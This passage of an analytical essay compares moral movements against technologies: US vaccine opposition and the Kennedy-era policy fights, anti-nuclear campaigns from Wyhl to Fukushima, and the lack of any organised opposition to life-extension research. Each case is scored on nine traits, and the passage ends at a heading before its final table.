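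The Catholic Church opposes abortion but permits vaccines made using cell lines from aborted fetuses. In 2005 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life said that parents could use them where no alternative existed, and that Catholics should press companies to develop one. The church's doctrinal office applied the same reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, and added that vaccination should as a rule be voluntary. Most other large religious bodies permit or encourage vaccination, though some strict Protestant communities in the Netherlands refuse it as interference with God's providence. Religious exemptions therefore protect many people whose own church does not share their objection.

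### Opponents in government

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had chaired the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, ended his presidential campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump. Trump nominated him as health secretary, and the Senate confirmed him in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48, which gave him an influence over health policy that his movement had never won through the courts.

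In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Their replacements voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunisations it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*.

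The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the new schedule, set aside the panel's votes and suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointees. He called some of them "distinctly unqualified". The government appealed only the suspension, and an appeals court heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the panel had not met since the ruling.

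President Trump tried again on 10 August, with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents to space them out (Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). It also called for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, as Wakefield had in 1998. According to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the order was expected to have little immediate effect because courts had blocked similar measures and more states were separating their policies from federal advice. Later that month the health department asked for public comments on how it categorises vaccines (Mogensen's *Trump administration quietly signals possible changes coming to childhood vaccine schedule*).

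Federal vaccine recommendations do not compel anyone, since the states decide what schools require. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that he wanted to end every vaccine mandate in the state. He argued on moral grounds, saying, "Your body is a gift from God." The state's narrower proposed rule would drop the school requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal vaccines (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). Only the legislature can remove the measles requirement. The rule would also extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs (CBS News, *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*). A legal petition stalled the plan in October (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

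### Coverage and measles

In a population with no immunity, one person with measles would infect about 15 others. To stop the virus from spreading, at least 14 of the 15 must be immune, or about 93 per cent, and health agencies aim for 95 per cent coverage because the vaccine occasionally fails. American kindergartners met that target in 2019–20. By 2025–26 more than three-quarters of states fell short of it, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026). Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows* that exemptions reached a record and more than 280,000 kindergartners lacked full protection against measles.

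Measles returned to the United States on a scale not seen since 1991. The CDC counted 2,289 cases in 2025 and three times as many by early December 2026. About 97 per cent of the 2026 patients were unvaccinated or did not know whether they had been vaccinated. On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status the country had held since 2000, because a single strain had been spreading there for at least 12 months (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026).

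Vaccination rates were falling before Kennedy took office, as his defenders point out, so his appointment cannot have started the decline. The coverage figures alone cannot show how much he has added to it. *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports that the North American outbreaks also began in 2024, in close-knit Mennonite communities. Kennedy has said that vaccination is the best way to stop measles, but state and local officials complain that he says it too rarely.

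Because of the outbreaks, supporters of vaccination can now point to victims too. Two unvaccinated children died in Texas in 2025. The parents of one told Children's Health Defense that they still would not recommend the vaccine.

### Score on the nine traits

Opposition to vaccines fits the definition of a durable moral movement if restricting a technology includes restricting the state's power to require it, because many campaigners would oppose mandates even if every vaccine were harmless. Groups that object only to particular side effects do not fit the definition. The scores below are for the United States.

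| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Parents name a child they believe a vaccine injured, usually without scientific support |
| Breach of a sacred boundary | Partly present | A minority treats bodily purity or the use of fetal cell lines as non-negotiable, but most religious bodies permit vaccination |
| Imposed exposure | Present | States require vaccines for school, although most grant exemptions |
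| Dread | Partly present | Some parents fear lasting harm to their own child, but few people expect a catastrophe |
| Benefits that its users do not feel | Present | A vaccinated child simply stays healthy |
| Clear culprit | Present | Opponents blame drug companies and health agencies |
| Site or product to target | Present | Parents can refuse a particular vaccine and protest at schools or legislatures |
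| Host organisation | Partly present | Some churches and conservative groups help, but vaccine opponents founded the main organisations themselves |
| Political opening | Present | Legislatures can widen exemptions, and an electoral alliance put an opponent in charge of federal health policy |

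## Nuclear power: local site disputes that became national movements

An accident at a nuclear power station would affect the whole district, so people who live near a planned one can protect themselves only by stopping construction. Parents who object to a vaccine, by contrast, can refuse it for their own child and accept the penalty. In the 1970s farmers, fishing families and students tried to stop construction at a handful of sites, and their disputes grew into national movements.

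A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

Western governments planned dozens of reactors after the oil crisis of 1973. West German planners expected electricity demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate, demand would double about every ten years.

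### Wyhl, 1975

In February 1975 the utility Badenwerk began clearing woodland outside Wyhl, a village in the wine-growing southwest of West Germany. On February 18 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the site and stopped every machine within an hour, according to Stephen Milder's article for the Environment & Society Portal (2013). Police removed them two days later with water cannon. That weekend more than 20,000 people demonstrated and reoccupied the site, which protesters held for most of the year.

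The vintners were defending their livelihood. They feared that steam from the cooling towers would shade the vines, and that the reactor would draw heavy industry into the valley. Students and scientists from nearby Freiburg knew more about radiation, and many of them opposed reactors anywhere. French protesters who had worked with the Germans against a planned lead works in Alsace the year before crossed the Rhine to join them.

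In *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics*, Milder argues that the coalition widened when people came to see the dispute as a matter of democracy. The state government that licensed the reactor also controlled the utility, Badenwerk, which kept building after a court had recommended a pause. But local opinion was divided, and 55 per cent of Wyhl's voters had agreed in January to sell Badenwerk the land.

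The occupiers left after the state agreed to negotiate. In 1977 a court in Freiburg blocked the reactor because its design lacked protection against a burst pressure vessel. A higher court overruled that decision in 1982, but by then electricity demand had grown far more slowly than planners had forecast, and the state never built the plant. Activists who tried to copy the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, ended up in pitched battles with police. Unlike the people around Wyhl, they had not spent years building local alliances, and the police were now better prepared.

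### Seabrook, 1976 and 1977

Wyhl also inspired protesters in Seabrook, a small town on the New Hampshire coast, where a utility planned two reactors. Residents worried that the cooling system would damage the clam beds, and that the beach roads were too narrow for summer crowds to escape if there were an accident. The town voted against the plant in March 1976. On 13 July a residents' group and 14 other citizens' groups formed the Clamshell Alliance, which wanted to end nuclear power throughout New England, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*.

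Students were a large part of the alliance. The Sun Journal reported that Arnie Alpert, an environmental science student at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, trained in nonviolence and filled two buses with other students. Members worked in "affinity groups" of ten to twenty people who made decisions and faced arrest together. They gave the police their plans in advance because they hoped to win over their opponents, according to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024).

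Police arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976 and 180 three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The state held many in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, which brought national publicity and gave activists from different places time to get to know each other. Similar alliances then formed from Maine to California, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*.

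The occupation did not stop the plant, and the alliance later split over whether to cut through the fences. Seabrook's owner went bankrupt in 1988 and abandoned the second reactor, but the first received its commercial licence in March 1990. The movement therefore spread from Seabrook despite losing there, as well as from a site where it won.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died.

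Before the Three Mile Island accident, Americans who wanted more reactors outnumbered those who did not by 26 percentage points in Harris polls. That lead fell to one point just after the accident and recovered to 12 by January 1980, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Gallup found that the share who opposed a reactor in their own area rose from 45 per cent in June 1976 to 60 per cent in April 1979. Much of that increase probably came before the accident, because Harris had already found 56 per cent opposed to a local reactor in October 1978.

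Few of these people wanted to abolish nuclear power. In polls after the accident, only 15 to 20 per cent wanted every reactor closed for good. Between 67 and 75 per cent supported a temporary halt until safety questions were settled, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Opposition to GM food was much less conditional, since most American opponents were absolutists.

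### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. It had no strong containment building, and for ten days a fire released radioactive material that spread across Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

In June 1986, 73 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed a local reactor. Gallup had not published the same comparison since 1979, so it is impossible to tell from its figures how much of the change was due to Chernobyl and how much to an earlier trend. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who studied decades of polls, wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Chernobyl turned American ambivalence into opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports his finding that the accident had little effect, and that opposition had grown in the early 1980s along with the build-up of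 nuclear weapons in Europe.

European countries reacted very differently to the fallout from Chernobyl. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests reported in newspapers from four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Wackersdorf less than a month before the accident. In the Netherlands, where the government quickly postponed its plans for new reactors, only a few dozen people attended the rallies. French protest barely grew. Officials in the German town of Kehl kept children off the grass, while officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg said the local lettuce was harmless.

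### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The government has attributed one death to radiation, but more than 2,000 people, many of them elderly, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

After the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power across 24 countries fell from 54 to 38 per cent, according to Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy*. A WIN-Gallup poll in 47 countries found a smaller fall, from 57 to 49 per cent, as Together Magazine reported. WIN-Gallup had asked people after the accident what they had thought before it. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, compared such answers with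 earlier surveys and found that people overestimate how much they have changed their minds.

*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) found that support for nuclear power fell most in countries closer to Japan and in those already building reactors. Support hardly changed in Britain or the United States, according to GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011). NS Energy reported that in a later Ipsos poll, support had recovered in 21 of 24 countries. All three accidents drew attention to nuclear power, but they led to large protests mainly where a movement was already active and had a decision to oppose.

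### Death rates and dread

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than most other sources. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data puts the rate at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The rate is about 25 for coal and 3 for gas, mostly because of air pollution. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, though estimates of the cancers that Chernobyl will eventually cause vary widely. If Chernobyl causes 60,000 deaths, far more than the World Health Organization expects, the nuclear rate would be about 0.6, still well below the rate for gas.

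In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The members feared a catastrophe that had not yet happened. They estimated that nuclear power caused about 20 deaths in an average year, their lowest figure for any of the 30, but would cause about a hundred times as many in a disastrous year.

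Part of this fear came from the atomic bomb, which had introduced most people to nuclear technology. A Dutch study that Bauer and colleagues cite found that people associated reactors with bombs more strongly after Chernobyl. People also cannot see or feel radiation, so they have to rely on officials to know whether they are in danger. The harm may appear as cancer decades later, and the waste will outlast any institution that guards it. Coal smoke kills more people, but it is familiar, and nobody expects it to force the sudden evacuation of a city.

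Critics of the public's judgement argue that this dread has led to deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year because Germany replaced nuclear electricity mainly with coal and other fossil fuels after 2011. On this view, people who oppose reactors to protect their children may be exposing them to greater harm.

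Defenders of the opposition reply that deaths per unit of electricity leave out much of what people reasonably care about. At Fukushima, people lost homes and farmland, and only a lucky wind spared Tokyo from evacuation, according to Bauer and colleagues. A record of a few decades provides little evidence about accidents that might happen once a century. The American nuclear industry also relies on a 1957 law that limits its liability for a major accident.

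People also had grounds to distrust the operators. Most Americans thought the company running Three Mile Island had concealed the danger, and Fukushima's operator had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. Nuclear waste also raises a moral question, because later generations cannot consent to guarding it. These are reasons for caution about reactors, but a country choosing between nuclear power and coal should also consider the deaths coal causes.

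### Open and closed political systems

Anti-nuclear movements in different countries had similar fears but unequal success. Herbert Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, explained this by how open each political system was to new demands and how able each government was to carry out its decisions. Openness depends on factors like the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. A government is more able to carry out its decisions when power is centralised, it controls the utilities and courts rarely overrule it.

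| Country | Openness to new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Usual tactics | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Elections and a referendum | A limit on reactors and a promise to phase them out |
| United States | Open | Weak | Lawsuits, hearings and ballots, with some occupations | Delays and cancellations |
| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrations and occupations | The government built its reactors |
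| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Demonstrations and occupations, with some lawsuits | Delays and stalemate |

In Kitschelt's account, opponents tend to work through institutions in open political systems and to confront the authorities in closed ones. A strong government can adopt a movement's demands or defeat the movement, but a weak one can do neither, so opponents win delays rather than a new policy.

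France fits this account well. Opponents there lost hope after the Socialists took office in 1981 and continued the nuclear programme. By 1988, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak, France had reached 103 per cent of its 1974 target for the share of electricity supplied by reactors, West Germany 72 per cent and Denmark 0 per cent. Opponents narrowly outnumbered supporters in France in 1978 but no longer did in 1987. In Denmark, opponents went from 3 points behind to 49 points ahead.

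Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people came to see nuclear power as a problem where movements had stopped it, and accepted it where movements had failed. Eight countries are a small sample, and Chernobyl happened between the two polls. But opinion in 1978 did not predict which movements would win, and this is evidence against the simpler view that governments followed public opinion. Protest between 1975 and 1989 was heavier in West Germany and Switzerland, where movements had partial success, than in France, where they failed, or the Netherlands, where they had already stopped new reactors.

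The German phase-out is harder for Kitschelt's scheme to explain, because the scheme implied stalemate. West Germany's electoral system gave seats to any party with at least 5 per cent of the vote, and anti-nuclear campaigners helped found the Greens, who entered the national parliament in 1983. In 1998 the Greens formed a government with the Social Democrats, and in 2000 that government agreed with utilities to close the reactors gradually. The movement had opened a system that Kitschelt classed as closed. He had allowed that protest could change institutions, but his four categories describe a country at one moment and do not predict when it will move from one category to another.

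Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010. After Fukushima she reversed course, and in June 2011 parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022. GlobeScan found that 52 per cent of Germans supported the policy that summer. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months, until 15 April 2023. By then campaigners had lost the public support they had when they won the closure law, and a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought closing the reactors was wrong.

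### Costs and falling demand

Protest did not cause every reactor cancellation. American electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year before 1973 and less than half as fast afterwards. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and high interest rates made the rest more expensive. They cancelled dozens of orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. Britain built less than half of what it had planned, but its anti-nuclear movement was weak, so Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the shortfall mainly to the industry's own problems.

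These causes are hard to separate at Seabrook. Its owners expected in 1972 to pay $973 million for two reactors and ended up paying $6.5 billion for one, the Sun Journal reported. Per reactor, that is about 13 times as much, or roughly four times after adjusting for inflation. Much of the increase was interest on loans the company carried while the plant was unfinished. Legal challenges delayed the plant, as did new safety rules after Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, Massachusetts also refused to help plan an evacuation of its towns near the plant.

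Opponents raised costs, and rising costs made it easier for governments and utilities to give in. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl and found that the outcome depended on public opinion, divisions among elites, political institutions and how achievable a movement's goals were. Falling demand can explain why utilities wanted fewer reactors in general, but not why Germany closed working ones.

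### The recovery of support

American opinion has swung back in favour of nuclear power. In 2016, when gas was cheap, 54 per cent of Americans opposed nuclear energy and 44 per cent favoured it. By March 2025, 61 per cent favoured it and 35 per cent were opposed, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Some polls suggest broader support. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports 77 per cent in favour, but its results have no category for undecided people.

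Support for nuclear power is weaker when the reactor would be local. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans favoured a reactor in their area and 53 per cent opposed one. Strong opposition had fallen from 44 per cent in 2001 to 34 per cent. Sixty per cent of men favoured a local reactor, compared with 31 per cent of women. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that opposition to local AI data centres is higher, at seven in ten Americans.

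Governments have changed course too. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, and President Trump signed orders to speed up reactor licensing. In December 2025 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata agreed to let Fukushima's operator restart a reactor there. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money and is due to reopen. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025. A referendum that August on restarting it failed because too few people voted, although about three-quarters of voters were in favour.

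Several changes probably contributed to the recovery. Climate change gave some environmentalists a reason to reconsider, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the growth of data centres made electricity supply seem more urgent. There has also been no accident on the scale of Fukushima since. Among Americans under 35, 26 per cent strongly oppose a local reactor, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 55 and over, many of whom remember Three Mile Island. According to ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, but concern about cost has not.

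Opposition to nuclear power fell by 19 percentage points in nine years, whereas the share of Americans who call embryonic stem cell research wrong has stayed within a nine-point range since 2005. Most opponents of nuclear power had objected to reactors because they seemed dangerous or unnecessary, so they could change their minds when the danger seemed smaller or the need greater. Committed opponents remain but have fewer sympathisers, though another serious accident could lead some of those who changed their minds to oppose reactors again.

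### Score on the nine traits

The anti-nuclear movement qualifies as a durable moral movement. Some of its organisations have campaigned for about fifty years, and their moral objection to nuclear waste would remain even if reactors never failed. Many of the farmers at Wyhl would not qualify on their own, because they mainly wanted to protect their vines. The scores below cover West Germany and the United States from 1975 to 1986, when the movement was at its height.

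| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Partly present | Chernobyl had named casualties, but opponents in both countries mostly warned of future harm |
| Breach of a sacred boundary | Partly present | Some refused to burden later generations with waste at any price, but most people's views depended on safety |
| Imposed exposure | Present | Neighbours could not avoid the risk without moving away |
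| Dread | Present | People associated reactors with the bomb, cancer and the loss of whole regions |
| Benefits that its users do not feel | Present | Electricity from a reactor is the same as any other |
| Clear culprit | Present | Opponents could blame a named utility and the officials who licensed it |
| Site or product to target | Present | Each reactor took years to build in one place |
| Host organisation | Present | Citizens' groups, environmentalists and peace groups took up the cause, although the German Greens grew out of it |
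| Political opening | Present | Courts, licensing hearings and state governments could delay construction |

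## Life extension: widespread unease but no movement

Many Americans think that much longer lives would be unnatural and bad for society, and prominent thinkers have made moral arguments for that view since the 1980s. Yet no sizeable organisation appears to have made stopping life-extension research its main aim. Opponents have no equivalent of the reactor site that the farmers at Wyhl could occupy or the utility they could blame, because nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in humans.

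### Slowing ageing and curing diseases

Life extension can mean anything that lengthens life, including clean water, but its critics mostly object to slowing the bodily decline that begins in early adulthood. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, called this "age-retardation" in *Beyond Therapy* (2003).

Curing diseases one at a time would add fewer years than people might expect. The council estimated that eliminating diabetes, cancer and cardiovascular disease would raise American life expectancy from 78 to about 90. Few people, if any, would live past the record age of 122, and many would spend the extra years with weak muscles or a failing memory. Slowing ageing could delay all of these problems at once and raise the maximum lifespan.

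### The case for a natural lifespan

Leon Kass, who chaired the council and had earlier objected to IVF, set out his case in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a 2001 essay in the religious magazine First Things. He argued that nobody can say how many extra years would be enough, so a wish for a few more is really a wish never to die. He also argued that mortality is good for people, and suggested that professional tennis players might not enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis. In his view, limited time makes people take life seriously, whereas Homer's immortal gods live shallow lives, and only someone who can die can give up life for a noble cause. Kass called the wish to stay young forever "in principle hostile to children", because children come to take their parents' place.

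The council applied these ideas to society as a whole. It described life as a series of stages that give one another meaning, and worried that people who stayed in their prime for many decades would put off making commitments and having children. Parents and managers would have little reason to make way, so the young would face a "glut of the able" above them. Because most people form their outlook early in life, companies and governments would also adapt more slowly.

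Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the council, argued similarly in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that political and social change often has to wait for one generation to replace another. The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that people have had the chance to live a full life by their late seventies or early eighties. After that age, he thought, public money should pay to relieve suffering but not to prolong life.

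Other critics worry about fairness. If the treatments are expensive, the rich could outlive everyone else by decades and hold on to their wealth and power. First Things' *The Vain Quest for Human Immortality* (2011) dismissed the research as a luxury that most of the world cannot afford.

### Replies to the critics

Supporters reply that ageing makes people ill. *Tragedy and delight* (2011) argues that slowing ageing could relieve suffering on a scale matched only by the development of antibiotics. Anyone who wants to preserve the natural life cycle must therefore explain why it is worth the cancer and dementia that come with it.

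The philosopher John Harris goes further. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, he holds that delaying a death is equivalent to saving a life, so a duty to do one is a duty to do the other. If the world became overcrowded, Harris would rather limit births than lifespans. Callahan's view implies that delaying a death is not equivalent to saving a life, because a death at 85 does not cut a life short the way a death at 25 does.

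A person who grows bored has a reason to stop treatment, but boredom does not justify a government ban. Kass himself allowed that learning and the best friendships might keep their appeal indefinitely. However, people may find it hard to stop. Kass thinks that gradually becoming frail makes people readier to die, and First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009), which is sympathetic to him, expresses doubt that healthy people could choose death once ageing was optional.

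Many of Kass's arguments defend mortality in general rather than a lifespan of 80 years. Someone who expected to live to 150 would still have to decide what to do before dying. The council conceded that critics could have raised some of the same questions in 1900, when American life expectancy was 48, and said it would not want to go back. But it argued that the gains since then had helped more people complete a natural lifespan, whereas slower ageing would change the lifespan itself. That argument persuades only people who already think the natural lifespan has some moral authority.

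The worry about stagnation is harder to dismiss, because individual choice cannot solve it. Each person could gain from living longer even if society became more rigid as a result. But term limits and retirement rules might address the problem while doing much less harm than letting people fall ill. Unequal access is likewise a reason to subsidise a treatment, though the rich would still benefit first if the price took decades to fall.

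### What the public thinks

For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight per cent said they would want such treatment and 56 per cent said they would not, although 68 per cent thought most other people would want it. Fifty-one per cent said the treatments would be bad for society, while 41 per cent said they would be good. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that the treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural", and two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would get them.

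Religious practice made little difference to these views. Among people who attended services at least weekly, 41 per cent thought the treatments would be good for society, the same share as among those who seldom or never attended. Most respondents had given the subject little thought, since 54 per cent had heard nothing about it before the interview.

Pew did not say how healthy a person of 120 would be. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) found in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* that far more people wanted longer lives when the question promised good health. Fear of frailty does not fully explain the reluctance, at least outside the United States. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would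 want to live if they could stay in the best of health forever. About 65 per cent chose an age between 60 and 90, and about 8 per cent wanted to live past 120.

Pew returned to the subject in September 2025 but did not repeat the question about treatment. It asked 8,750 adults how long they would like to live, and the median answer was 90, the same as in 2013 (Pew Research Center, 2025). The share who wanted to live past 100 was 11 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in 2013.

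Two newer polls come closer to Pew's original questions. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults for National Geographic. About two-thirds worried about the ethical risks of life-extending technologies, yet 42 per cent would take a daily cell-rejuvenating pill if regulators approved it. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, which lobbies for longevity research, published the other poll, Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), which covered 755 registered voters.

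| Poll | Question | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2013 | Would you want treatment to live to at least 120? | 38 | 56 |
| Pew Research Center, 2013 | Would such treatments be good or bad for society? | 41 | 51 |
| Public Policy Polling, 2025 | Do you support research that treats cellular ageing in order to prevent diseases? | 80 | 9 |
| Public Policy Polling, 2025 | Should lifespans keep increasing if medicine allows it? | 76 | 8 |
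| McKeever, 2026 | Would society benefit if people lived past 150? | 41 | About 25 |

Question wording probably explains much of the variation between surveys. Before asking about research, Public Policy Polling told voters that leading scientists had identified cellular ageing as the root cause of nine of the ten leading causes of death. In the National Geographic survey, by contrast, only 9 per cent saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. People seem much more comfortable with preventing the diseases of old age than changing how long humans live, even when the same drug would do both.

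### The first human trials

Shinya Yamanaka's method of turning adult cells into something like embryonic ones has since led to a possible treatment for ageing. In partial reprogramming, scientists stop the process early, so that a nerve cell, for example, regains some youthful functions but remains a nerve cell. The American company Life Biosciences uses three of Yamanaka's four genes and omits the fourth, which can cause cancer. A virus carries the genes into the eye, and an antibiotic switches them on.

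According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma received the first injection in California in April 2026. By October three people had received the treatment. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. Three patients are too few to establish that the treatment works, and a result in one eye is weak evidence about ageing in the rest of the body.

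The published criticism has been about safety. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), some scientists fear that the genes could stay slightly active and cause tumours, and that a disaster would set back the whole field. But McKeever quotes Yamanaka himself calling for a public discussion of anti-ageing research because it touches on "societal balance, life, and death".

### Montana's experimental clinics

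Supporters of longer lives have organised more effectively than critics. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* reports that in 2023 the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives backed a Montana law that opened experimental drugs to patients who were not dying. In May 2025 the governor signed a second law, which made Montana the first state to license experimental treatment centres, according to the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (2025). The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reported that many of the bill's supporters at a legislative hearing came from national organisations interested in longevity. The state's rules took effect on 25 July 2026.

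The first therapy cleared under the law is for hearing loss rather than ageing. It combines sounds with an antihistamine, according to Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026). But the Center for Genetics and Society notes that anyone who gives informed consent and can pay may in principle use the centres, including healthy people who hope to live longer.

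Opponents of these laws have focused on the danger to patients. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* cites medical ethicists who point out that about 90 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail. When New Hampshire considered a similar bill, Georgina Lambert testified that it would weaken oversight and shift the risk onto desperate people. Better evidence or stricter supervision could meet both objections but would not satisfy Kass.

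### Why no movement formed

No movement has formed against life extension partly because there is no working treatment, and people rarely organise against something that may never exist. But that isn't the full explanation, because anti-abortion groups fought embryonic stem cell research before it had cured anyone, and the German Greens opposed GM crops before farmers could buy them. Opponents of stem cell research believed that scientists were already killing human beings in the laboratory, which nobody believes about research on ageing.

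Life extension also has no obvious victim. In Kass's account, a very long life harms the person who lives it. Others might lose out too, such as workers who wait decades for a promotion, but they could not trace their loss to a particular treatment. Campaigners against GM food did not need a named victim because shoppers were eating the food without knowing it. Nobody will take an anti-ageing drug by accident, so opponents of life extension cannot make that complaint. The lack of a single site matters less, since stem cell researchers also worked in scattered laboratories.

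The medical framing also protects the research. Life Biosciences says it is treating one age-related disease at a time, and few people would protest against a glaucoma trial. Doing so would be especially awkward for churches that run hospitals. Pope Benedict XVI warned in 2010, according to Pew, that endless life on earth "would be no paradise", but the Catholic Church did not start a campaign. Partial reprogramming destroys no embryos, so anti-abortion groups have no particular reason to oppose it.

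The critics also gave potential followers little to demand. The council raised questions but did not propose a ban, and it even predicted that the "vast majority of us" would use an effective treatment. Kass wrote that he did not expect to persuade many people.

### If a treatment worked

A proven treatment would remove the first of these explanations, but it would also create supporters. Patients who regained their sight would defend it, as parents defended IVF. Users of a drug that only slowed ageing might be less loyal to it, because they would still fall ill, only later, and nobody could tell them how much later.

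If the treatment caused cancer, injured patients and their families could become the identifiable victims that opponents now lack. They would probably demand better testing, and people who could not afford the treatment would probably demand access, but neither group would have much reason to want a ban. Clinics would give protesters somewhere to gather. Selling the treatment to healthy people would also make it look less like medicine, which might trouble religious conservatives who did not object to curing glaucoma.

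Life extension could indirectly force people who refuse treatment to work longer. If most people lived to 120, governments would probably raise the pension age for everyone. In the National Geographic survey, only 16 per cent said they would delay retirement in return for ten more healthy years. A dispute over pensions could draw in unions, which have the members and money that the philosophers lacked, but it would be about work rather than the natural lifespan.

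### Unnatural is not the same as forbidden

A majority of Americans called life extension unnatural, and it would alter something more basic than the genes of a soybean, yet no movement has formed against it. This suggests that offending people's sense of the natural order is not enough to produce a movement. But a person can find a treatment unnatural and still want it for a sick parent. Pew did not ask whether the government should ban life extension whatever the benefits, so its survey cannot show how many of that majority were absolutists.

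This case is limited evidence because people have not yet had to decide about a real treatment. Widespread unease and serious moral arguments have not produced a movement in more than twenty years, but one could still form.

### Score on the nine traits

The scores below are for the United States in 2026.

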